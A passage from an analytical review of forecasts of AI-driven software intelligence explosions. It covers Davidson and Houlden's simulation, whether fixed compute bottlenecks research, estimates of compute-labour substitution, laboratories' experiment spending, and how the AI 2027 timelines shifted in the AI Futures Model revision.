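Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It randomly draws the initial speed-up in software progress from between 2 and 32, with a median of 8, and r from between 0.4 and 3.6. r then falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. A year of progress means a year at the recent rate, which was about tenfold growth in effective compute, with software responsible for half of that growth.

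| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the first column to 60 and 20 per cent.

The one-year figures depend less on the feedback loop than they seem to. Three years of overall progress equals six years of ordinary software progress, so fitting it into one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. The initial speed-up alone exceeds six in 60 per cent of draws. Ten years of progress requires a speed-up of 20, which the initial speed-up exceeds in 17 per cent of draws. Both percentages almost match the published results, because runs that accelerate after the start roughly cancel out those that slow down. Feedback makes a clear difference over four months. Fitting three years of progress into that time requires an 18-fold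 speed-up, which 41 per cent of runs achieve, although the initial speed-up is that large in only 21 per cent of draws.

The median settings produce hardly any acceleration. Since r starts at 1.2 and falls to zero at the limit, it drops below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to that limit, measured in powers of ten. By then the pace of progress has risen by a third at most. Someone could therefore accept the 60 per cent figure and still doubt that AI progress would ever sustain its own acceleration.

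The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. Davidson and Houlden cite another paper's survey of five researchers, whose guesses for the speed-up in overall progress ranged from twofold to 20-fold. Davidson and Houlden's own equation gives a 15-fold speed-up for software. They chose a lower median because less capable AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

The distance to the physical limits is even more of a guess. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 FLOP, compared with 10^24 for everything a person learns in a lifetime. Allowing for uncertainty, they assume that AI could become a hundred to a million times more efficient before it matched human learning. They then list ways AI could learn more efficiently than people. The brain may get far too little data for its size, and correcting that could improve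 efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300, and a better learning algorithm 3 to 30. Multiplying all their guesses gives 4 to 14 powers of ten beyond human learning. They cut the 14 to 10 because it seemed too high and some of the gains might overlap. In total, they estimate that software could improve by 6 to 16 powers of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates.

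The assumed range of remaining progress strongly limits the simulation's results. In 40 per cent of runs, fewer than ten years of progress remain, so those runs cannot produce ten years of progress in one year, whatever happens to r. Davidson and Houlden also conclude that progress won't average 30 times its recent pace over a year without a major change of paradigm. This follows directly from their assumption that at most 16 years of progress remain.

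The simulation can fairly be criticised as more elaborate than its evidence warrants. The authors don't explain why a better learning algorithm might be worth 30 times as much but not 300 or 3,000 times. Running thousands of random draws shows precisely what such guesses imply, but doesn't improve them. However, the equations take only a few lines, and the authors spend most of the paper explaining how they chose the numbers. They also warn of "garbage in, garbage out" and tell readers not to trust the exact figures. The simulation is still useful for trying different assumptions. In one variant, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, which means starting with a higher r and further from the limit. The chance of ten years of progress in one then rises to 32 per cent, while the chance of three years of progress in one hardly changes.

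### The time needed to retrain

Better algorithms don't produce a better model until somebody trains a new one or updates an old one. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. This delay is separate from r and would remain even if research were instantaneous. If every doubling of software needed a new one-month training run, ten doublings would take at least ten months.

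Eth and Davidson expect companies to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. Suppose a run takes two months and algorithms become 30 times as efficient. The company could cut the next run to a third of that time and still have a tenfold gain left to make the model more capable. If each run is somewhat shorter than the last, retraining slows the explosion but doesn't stop it.

Davidson and Houlden model this by halving the length of training whenever the pace of research doubles, with each halving requiring one extra doubling of software. In the example where β = 1 and r = 1.3, all the doublings together would then take about 6.8 times as long as the first, instead of 5.3 times. The simulation's results hardly change. However, the variant assumes that training can become shorter without limit, which is the point in dispute. Companies can also improve a trained model through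 fine-tuning, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either approach could go.

### Whether fixed compute stops the process

Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity of substitution, σ, to 1, so a shortage of experiments slows research but never caps it. Epoch AI raises the main objection in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. If researchers' effort were the only input, Epoch AI would consider a software explosion about as likely as not. But it thinks research also needs data from experiments, and that neither input can easily replace the other. It argues that an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold if σ is as low as in American manufacturing.

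Epoch AI adds that compute for AI experiments and AI software efficiency have both grown three- to fourfold a year, faster than in other kinds of software, which suggests that one depends on the other. It also points out that scientists have automated much of their programming without an explosion of discoveries, but concedes that all this evidence is low-quality. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* cites the same shortage of experiment compute, and a shortage of real-world data, as reasons to doubt that AI will take over all remote work within a few years.

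Any σ below 1 eventually stops the process because, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* explains, it puts an upper bound on research effort. Progress could keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one easier, and in that case human researchers could cause an explosion without AI.

How soon the process stops depends on ρ, the substitution parameter in the CES formula. As labour grows while compute stays fixed, each further increase in labour adds less, so r falls. The table assumes that labour and compute start with equal weight, that r starts at 1.5, and that the number of experiments stays constant. The last column uses Davidson and Houlden's 900-fold increase in labour, from 30 copies running at 30 times human speed.

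| ρ | Growth in labour at which r falls to 1 | r after a 900-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 (manufacturing) | 5.7-fold | 0.2 |
| −0.2 | 32-fold | 0.6 |
| −0.1 | about 1,000-fold | 1.0 |
| 0 | never | 1.5 |

Davidson writes that he isn't sure how Epoch AI arrived at less than a tenfold improvement. The first row of the table shows one way to get that result. In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, he also argues that differences within his preferred range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests this is roughly true of the speed of research, but that acceleration is more sensitive to ρ. At ρ = −0.2, full automation would make research about ten times as fast, and progress would then slow down.

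Forethought's reply that the CES formula is being extrapolated too far beyond its data is a reason to doubt the exact ceiling, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is high. Davidson argues for a high ceiling by asking what unlimited superintelligent researchers could do with today's chips, and he finds any ceiling below a tenfold speed-up implausible. In a related thought experiment, Chan and colleagues suggest that progress would slow dramatically if a laboratory's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. But that slowdown would be weak evidence about the effect of adding researchers or speeding them up. Under the formula with ρ = −0.4, a tenfold cut in labour makes research four times slower, while a tenfold increase makes it only 2.4 times faster.

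Another reply is that AI would choose experiments better. Eth and Davidson expect it to remove bugs beforehand, concentrate on the most promising ideas and stop each run as soon as the result is clear. These steps would save compute, but only until no waste is left. For acceleration to continue, experiments would have to keep needing less compute. If the compute needed per experiment fell as fast as the compute needed to run each AI researcher, both inputs would grow together and the ceiling would disappear.

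The best evidence that small experiments can replace large ones is that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Small runs can show how well a known method scales up, but it is harder to tell from them whether a new method will still be better at full size. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithms that improve large models most also take the most compute to find and validate. If that pattern holds, the most valuable experiments are the hardest to run with less compute.

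AI researchers might instead move to work that needs less compute, such as prompting, fine-tuning and building tools around existing models. They might even give up training and design AI systems by hand, though doing this for advanced AI remains speculative. In Forethought's note, Davidson argues that only one such route has to succeed, whereas the CES formula treats every input as indispensable. His point is valid if one of these routes goes far enough by itself. But Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that improvements made after training may run into strong diminishing returns if the underlying model stays the same. Eth and Davidson also observe that fine-tuning is becoming longer and more central to building capable AI, so it may not continue to need so little compute.

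Forethought's strongest reply is therefore that experiments can be made to use less compute, and this is the reply that measurements could settle. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful algorithms they find.

Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute, equivalent to about five years of progress at recent rates, in under a year without new hardware. Epoch AI calls a software explosion unlikely by default but does not give a probability, and Davidson finds it hard to tell whether he and Epoch disagree.

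## Estimates of how much compute AI research needs

Epoch AI and Davidson used a value of σ from factories in their arguments about AI laboratories. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in AI laboratories. They collected figures for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek, starting in 2014 for DeepMind and ending in 2024 for all four. They then looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as the relative cost of the two changed.

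The value of σ matters because a σ below 1 would rule out an explosion unless discoveries made later ones easier. In their model, an explosion requires λ/β above 1 if σ is above 1, and λ/β above 2 if σ is exactly 1 and compute and labour have equal weight.

### What relative prices reveal

Over those years, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that could easily replace people with compute would have responded by buying far more compute per employee. A company that needed the two in fixed proportions would have kept its mix however cheap compute became. If every company chooses the cheapest mix for the research it wants done, then

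ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where K is research compute, H is headcount, w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. If a one per cent rise in wages relative to compute prices goes with a 2 per cent rise in compute per employee, σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a second version, in which research needs experiments close in size to the largest training runs. A laboratory can run more of these if it has more research compute, but fewer if the largest runs grow. With T for training compute, the equation becomes

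ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1−σ) · ln T + constant

The two versions give opposite answers because one uses the price of computation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Companies shifted their spending from wages towards compute. In the first version, they moved towards an input whose price was falling, as buyers of substitutes do. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In the second version, companies therefore spent a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

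| Data used | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |

Each observation is one company in one year. The standard errors in brackets allow for mistakes in the underlying figures as well as for chance.

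A negative σ makes no economic sense, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, no number of AI researchers could speed up progress without more experiments. Forethought calculates that progress could reach at most about 30 times today's pace at ρ = −0.2, the least favourable value in its preferred range, which corresponds to a σ of 0.83. But the estimate of −0.10 is too imprecise to establish that σ is zero. Two standard errors above it is 0.74, slightly higher than the value from American manufacturing, which allows research to go nearly six times as fast.

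The data are patchy. Headcounts come from a business database and include staff who do no research. Company accounts give the wage bill for DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For the remaining years and companies, Whitfill and Wu estimated wages from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They also had to guess which chips each company was renting.

The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong." If companies could once run more of these experiments than they can now, as Forethought believes, then they ran fewer as the experiments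 became more expensive, and the true σ is higher than the estimate.

The same assumption puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, since K is T divided by three. That explains much of its nearly perfect fit. The regression effectively tests whether a company with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when wages rose relative to compute prices. The regression shows no such response, but that could have many causes in an industry where companies were hiring as fast as they could. Both versions assume that each company had the cheapest mix of people and compute every year, so slow hiring or bulk discounts on chips would distort either estimate.

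Whitfill and Wu don't commit to either version. The first relies on somewhat better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed drastically. Neither version covers the conditions of a software explosion, in which the number of AI researchers would multiply while compute stayed the same. In these companies, compute per employee rose.

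### If better software makes experiments cheaper

In an exchange with Whitfill and Wu, Davidson used his point that better software makes experiments cheaper to argue that an explosion is possible even if σ is below 1. If efficiency multiplies experiments as well as AI researchers, the law of motion is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · F(A·K, A·I)^λ

where I is the inference compute that runs AI researchers and F combines the two inputs with the CES formula. Doubling A doubles both inputs, so F doubles whatever the value of σ. An explosion needs only λ/β above 1.

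Whitfill and Wu agreed, noting that the argument requires the same algorithmic progress to reduce the compute needed for both AI researchers and experiments, which they thought fairly reasonable. Another participant was less sure, because most experiments may be training runs while AI researchers mostly use inference. Whitfill and Wu also considered what happens if the two efficiencies improve separately. If σ is below 1, the slower one limits progress, and an explosion requires high enough returns in both, unless ideas become easier to find. They conceded that σ matters less than they had thought, because it affects the outcome only when one kind of efficiency can sustain acceleration and the other can't.

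Whitfill and Wu also pointed out that Davidson's argument fails if experiments have to match the largest training runs. Better algorithms make a given experiment more informative, but they improve the largest models by the same factor, so a laboratory still can't run more experiments at the frontier. They suggested a way round this, which Davidson endorsed. A laboratory could stop pushing the frontier for a while, train models of the same ability with less and less compute, build up an enormous workforce of them, and only then use that workforce to develop something more capable. Whitfill and Wu wanted to think further about this strategy, which depends on whether lessons from the smaller runs would still hold when the laboratory returned to large ones.

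The exchange also exposed a problem with the first estimate. If better algorithms let researchers do more with the same compute, the effective price of compute fell faster than chip rental prices did. Whitfill and Wu assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, adjusted the price accordingly, and got a σ of 0.89 with a standard error of about 0.1. They report this figure in the paper's appendix and describe it as qualitatively similar to the other results, although it is on the other side of the threshold.

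This correction appears to be incomplete. The formula they gave in the exchange adjusts the price of compute but not its quantity, and algorithms that make effective compute cheaper also give each employee more of it. If all the series followed steady trends, adjusting both would put σ at about 1.5. The first version would therefore still imply that compute and labour are substitutes, though weaker ones than Whitfill and Wu originally found. The two versions would then put σ on opposite sides of 1, and the choice between them depends on how large an experiment has to be.

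### What laboratories spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of this paid for the final training runs of models that it released or announced. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so part of it is a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over an unstated number of years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so doubled the $1 billion. This assumption hardly matters, since the share for final runs would be about 12 per cent with one year and 8 per cent with three. The cost of the final runs is less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates that the final run used 40,000 to 100,000 chips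 for 90 to 165 days.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) checked whether OpenAI was unusual, using two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, that had disclosed their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong.

| Company | Compute for research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
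| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The evidence is mixed on whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai is a counterexample. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost could be anything from $5 million to $51 million. Denain and Wu add that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments' share of actual computation is lower than their share of spending.

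Even so, the figures are far from the ratio that Whitfill and Wu used. They assumed that research compute was a third of training compute, while Epoch AI's estimate implies that OpenAI spent nine times as much on everything else as on final runs. The two ratios separate research from training differently. An error in the ratio does not affect the estimates of σ if it is the same every year, because the constant in the equation absorbs it. It matters if the ratio changed between 2014 and 2024, and nobody has published figures for the earlier years. The allocation can change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024.

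High spending on experiments shows that laboratories consider them worth the money, but it doesn't prove that compute is a bottleneck. If laboratories spend efficiently, the share going to compute measures how much a small increase in compute would help them today. How well a much larger number of researchers could manage with the same compute depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, which can't be inferred from the spending share alone because any value of σ is compatible with the same share.

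### The experiments nobody has published

Ho and Whitfill conclude that more analysis of past data won't settle the question. Besides the trial with randomly chosen compute budgets, they suggest testing how often algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If most do, researchers can make progress with small experiments. But testing this at the frontier requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

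The trial with random budgets was still only a proposal in September 2026, when Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, asked laboratories to give teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest two cheaper alternatives. A laboratory could use AI agents instead of human researchers, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

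The survey would be cheap but could settle only part of the dispute. With equal weights in the CES formula, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 1.41 if σ is 1 and 1.38 if σ is 0.71, a difference no manager could notice. The survey could detect a σ near zero, because doubling the staff would then achieve nothing.

A trial can test much larger changes by cutting compute. Under the formula, cutting a team's compute to a hundredth of its usual level creates the same imbalance as giving it a hundred times as many researchers. Progress would fall to 10 per cent of its normal pace if σ is 1, and to 4 per cent if σ is 0.71. A laboratory could run this trial with a few small teams, though it would need enough of them to distinguish a difference of this size from chance. The teams would also need time to adapt, since researchers used to plentiful compute may at first work badly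 without it.

The nearest thing to such a trial is a METR test from July 2026 that Cunningham and colleagues describe. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. METR varied how much the agents could spend. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars, whereas people kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 of labour per 1 per cent gain in speed. This suggests that the returns from spending more on current agents diminish quickly. The test can't show whether labour or compute was the scarce input, because the agents' budget covered both their running costs and their experiments. The agents' results also come from a single run.

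### Algorithms that need large training runs

Compute could limit progress even if researchers have enough for experiments, because they may also need ever larger training runs to benefit from the algorithms they discover. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) arrived at this possibility in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* when they tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

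"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" measured how much more compute small models needed when one innovation, such as a newer activation function or optimiser, was removed at a time. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the standard design for language models until the Transformer replaced it after 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the innovations' effects partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data and other untested changes brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained out of an estimated gain of about 22,000.

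Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. If the avoidable part of the prediction error falls as C^(−a) for the old design and C^(−b) for the new one, where C is training compute and b is larger than a, the old design needs compute proportional to C^(b/a) to match the new one. The new design's advantage therefore grows as C^(b/a − 1), even without further discoveries.

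Switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed at the scale of 2023 by a factor of 352, based on extrapolation. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between larger models and more text, reduced it by another factor of 3.7. Both changes helped more at large scale. Measured in powers of ten, they supply 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues can account for. Someone who trained only small models, with about 10^16 FLOP, would have gained perhaps 20-fold in the same period, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law would give over a decade.

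There is good evidence that the advantage grows, but its size at the frontier is much less certain. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from models with at most 29 million parameters to training runs of up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so small errors in the exponents make a large difference. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the difference between the exponents by a quarter. Few people have studied how to train large LSTMs well, so better training settings might reduce the advantage. The study also ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has since become a large part of training.

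In their results, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. A series of increasingly large Transformers of a recent type improves by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold. A forecaster who applies the 63 per cent rate to a future with constant training compute is projecting gains that came from building larger models.

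If the best algorithms look unremarkable in small runs, or even do worse, researchers need large runs to find them. This supports the version of Whitfill and Wu's model in which experiments have to be close to frontier scale, and is consistent with Josephson's finding that the most valuable algorithms took the most compute to validate.

### What happens to r when training runs stop growing

The extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, in which new algorithms help only if there is enough training compute, has a simple formula:

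C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, matching the usual formula, A × T. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. If the company later doubles its training compute to 200, capability rises to 40,000 because more of the existing algorithmic progress becomes usable. At the limit, better algorithms no longer make AI more capable, so the feedback loop stops, however good AI has become at research.

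Real algorithms are unlikely to behave so abruptly, but a milder dependence on compute is enough to change the forecast. When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose a forecaster measures an r of 1.3 while training compute is growing, and progress would have been half as fast without that growth. The r for a fixed stock of chips is then 0.65. With β = 1, an r of 1.3 means each doubling of efficiency takes about 19 per cent less time than the one before. With an r of 0.65, each doubling takes about 27 per cent longer, so progress no longer accelerates on its own.

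Half is a reasonable guess at the size of the effect. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the Gundlach team's work as showing 1.5-fold progress a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, which makes progress at small scale 44 per cent as fast in logarithmic terms. The 88 per cent figure would be the wrong discount, because a laboratory whose training compute stops growing keeps the full benefit of the Transformer at the scale it has reached and loses only further growth in that benefit. It may also be able to find new algorithms that work at its present scale but would have been useless ten years ago.

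Davidson and Houlden already make a reduction of this kind. They cut r from 3 to 1.7, reasoning that researchers would no longer be finding new algorithms for increasingly large computers. Halving their final value of 1.2 would therefore count the effect twice. Replacing their reduction with a full halving would lower the final value to about 1.06. Their median case is so close to the threshold that this small change would remove most of the remaining acceleration.

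The main counterargument is that research followed scale because scale was available. To illustrate this, Cunningham and colleagues imagine a world in which people know exactly which designs would lead to superintelligence but lack the compute to use them efficiently. One reason the real world looks different may be that nobody with a small computer had an incentive to look for such designs, or any means of testing them. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have that incentive.

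Historical evidence can't refute this reply, because training compute never stopped growing. But many academics have worked with small budgets and had reason to want algorithms that suited them, yet Gundlach and colleagues find only modest gains at small scale, which counts somewhat against the reply. Those academics often hoped that larger laboratories would adopt their ideas, however, and they were far fewer than the automated researchers in these forecasts. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that dependence on scale can support an argument for or against a software explosion, depending on the rest of the model. If a forecaster takes r from historical data, though, the correction lowers it. Some of the measured progress came from growing training runs, and a forecast with a fixed stock of chips has to subtract that part before comparing r with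 1.

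## AI 2027 and its revision: how added inputs moved the dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The models behind the scenario had no term for experiment compute. By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, had built a new model that included experiment compute and had calculated how far each change moved the date. Few other forecasts allow such a comparison.

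When the scenario was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland says the scenario's dates were close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. His median had moved later by the time they published.

### The April 2025 models

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimate when a company will have a superhuman coder. They define this as AI that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5 per cent of its compute.

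Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extends METR's trend in the time horizon of AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80 per cent time horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years on METR's tasks, partly because real work gives less feedback than those tasks do, while Jurkovic guessed a month and a half. Both expected the horizon to double every 4.5 months at first. They thought a steady pace was about as likely as one in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last.

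Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years, at 2,000 hours each, takes about 16 doublings. Without any help from AI in research, those doublings would take about six years at a steady pace, or three if each were shorter than the last. With small adjustments for cost, speed and unreleased models, the dates would be mid-2031 and mid-2028. The model's dates at median settings were September 2028 and January 2027. Most of the difference comes from the research help AI was supposed to give before it became a superhuman coder.

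Lifland and Jurkovic represented this help as a multiplier on algorithmic progress, which they took to be half of all AI progress in 2024. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic's was 5.5. The multiplier rose gradually from about 1 until the superhuman coder arrived. Labour was the only input to software progress in these equations, but Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for scarce compute when they guessed the size of the multiplier. They thought, for example, that a 50 per cent gain in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15 per cent. This allowance was fixed, so compute could not become scarcer in the model as the number of AI workers grew.

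Lifland put more weight on another method, which starts from the date when AI masters RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks. The method then adds the time needed to close the gaps between those tasks and real work, such as handling large codebases. It uses the same multiplier.

A separate model covered takeoff. For each step from superhuman coder to superintelligence, it took an estimate of how long people alone would need and divided it by a multiplier that rose along the way. A step that would take people four years takes less than six months at a multiplier of 8.5. The model held compute fixed. Its returns to research, r, were 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another, so each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. All the doublings together would take a little over three times as long as the first. The values of r were calculated from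 a guess of how long people would need for the first step, not from measurements.

### Objections and corrections

The original AI 2027 forecast also included later dates from the forecasting company FutureSearch. Its three forecasters gave an overall median of 2033 for the superhuman coder, compared with 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. They expected the time-horizon gap to close faster than Lifland did, but they thought AI would take longer to learn to work without feedback from automatic scoring. They allowed 18 months for this, while Lifland allowed six and Jurkovic three, and they pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times. The model had no term for data, but FutureSearch also warned that AI might need synthetic data to learn such complex work and that producing it could be a huge challenge.

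A different problem is that, with shrinking doubling times, the measured starting point hardly affects the forecast. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. An AI limited to one-second tasks in March 2025 would then reach the ten-year horizon only about five months after an AI that started at 15 minutes. Lifland replies that the probability of such a curve should depend on the starting point, because he finds the arguments for it stronger at long horizons. In May 2025 he replaced the fixed probability with one that rises as the horizon grows, which moved the median of the time-horizon method back by five months.

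Lifland says that Peter Johnson, who had sent him feedback, suggested or inspired all of his changes in May. The largest concerned diminishing returns, which the April model had not handled properly. Lifland combined labour and compute into research effort and assumed, as Davidson had in 2023, that each doubling of total effort brings the same amount of progress. That change alone delayed the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by 13 months in the time-horizon method and by eight months in the other method. With the remaining changes, the median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon method and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the other.

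Lifland and Jurkovic later disclosed a bug as well. They had meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1, but their code interpolated the whole multiplier. Halfway between multipliers of 1.1 and 8.5, the code gave 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. It therefore greatly overstated how much AI helped in the early years, which made the median about nine months too early.

### The AI Futures Model

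In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both models with a single three-stage model that uses the same equations from the present day to superintelligence.

The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace a project's entire coding staff without slowing the project down. This is an easier target than a superhuman coder, which has to be far faster than the staff. The model uses the time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. It then calculates when the leading company will have that much, given the projected growth of its chips and staff and the help it gets from AI.

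Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company can run. The model combines them with a CES formula, and the median ρ of −0.155 makes them slight complements.

Research taste is a separate input because it changes how much the company learns from each experiment. The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which can take over all AI research because its taste matches the best human researcher's. In the third stage, AI improves without human help until it reaches superintelligence or the limits of what is possible. By then, faster coding adds less and less because experiment compute is limited. A fast takeoff therefore has to come mainly from better taste, which speeds up progress even if the number of experiments stays the same.

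| Input | *AI 2027* models, April 2025 | AI Futures Model, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding by AI | Responsive, through the multiplier | Responsive |
| Research taste | No separate term before the superhuman coder; part of the multiplier afterwards | Responsive |
| Human staff | Scheduled, with slower growth from about 2028 | Scheduled, with slower growth than before |
| Training compute | Scheduled, with slower growth from 2029; fixed after the superhuman coder | Scheduled |
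| Experiment compute | Omitted | Scheduled |
| Electricity and money | Only through the compute schedule | Only through the compute schedule |
| Data | Omitted | Omitted; keeps pace with algorithms |
| Chip design and production by AI | Omitted | Omitted |
| Oversight | Omitted; no deliberate slowdown | Omitted |

### Where the five years came from

With median settings, the new model gives December 2031 for the superhuman coder. The April model gave January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon took less time than the last, as in the new model's median case. The AI Futures Project divides the roughly five-year difference into four parts.

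| Change | Delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter estimates | about 1 year | Mostly new judgments and data on time horizons |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | about 2 years | Corrected errors and a more cautious method |
| Slower growth of compute and staff | about 1 year | New schedule for inputs already in the model |
| Experiment compute | about 1 year | Added input |

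Only the last year comes from adding an input. Another comes from changing the assumptions about existing inputs, with the leading company's chips and workforce now expected to grow more slowly. This split is approximate and probably depends on the order of the changes, because they interact. Even so, a reader who knew only that the new model included experiment compute would greatly overestimate its effect on the date.

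The largest part, two years, has several causes. One is the April model's assumption that if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, software would improve twice as fast for ever. In the law of motion, this sets β to zero, so ideas never get harder to find. The forecasters write that they had not realised they were making this assumption. A forecaster can count labour correctly and still get a date that is much too early if the equation leaves out the growing difficulty of research.

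In the new model, AI also speeds up research less in the years before the superhuman coder. About half of this reduction comes from fixing the interpolation bug. The rest comes from changing the interpolation method, which assumed that AI halfway to a superhuman coder, measured in powers of ten of effective compute, would already provide half of the eventual speed-up on a logarithmic scale.

Slower-than-expected growth in the 80 per cent time horizon accounts for 0.6 years of the one-year shift that came from new parameters. So nearly all of the revision came from reconsidering the model rather than from events in the eight months since April. The authors say this is also true of the change in their own views.

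Lifland's and Kokotajlo's personal forecasts moved less than the model's. In April 2025, Lifland had already added about a year and a half to his model's date because he suspected it contained mistakes he hadn't found. His overall median for the superhuman coder was then 2030. In December, his median for the automated coder, an easier milestone, was 2032. Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 for the superhuman coder to late 2029 for the automated coder.

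The revision still assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, and this assumption matters as much as everything the revision changed. If Kokotajlo assumes a steady exponential instead and keeps his other settings the same, his model's date for the automated coder moves five years later, to 2034. If he also uses the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the date comes back to 2030. The shape of the curve is not an input to research, and nobody had data on horizons of months or years from which to choose it.

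### Takeoff without more chips

To compare the new model with a software intelligence explosion, the AI Futures Project asked what would happen after full automation if research taste were the only thing that improved. If each doubling of research uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research, then takes less time than the last, the authors call the result a taste-only singularity. The length of each doubling relative to the one before is

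b = 2^(β/s − 1)

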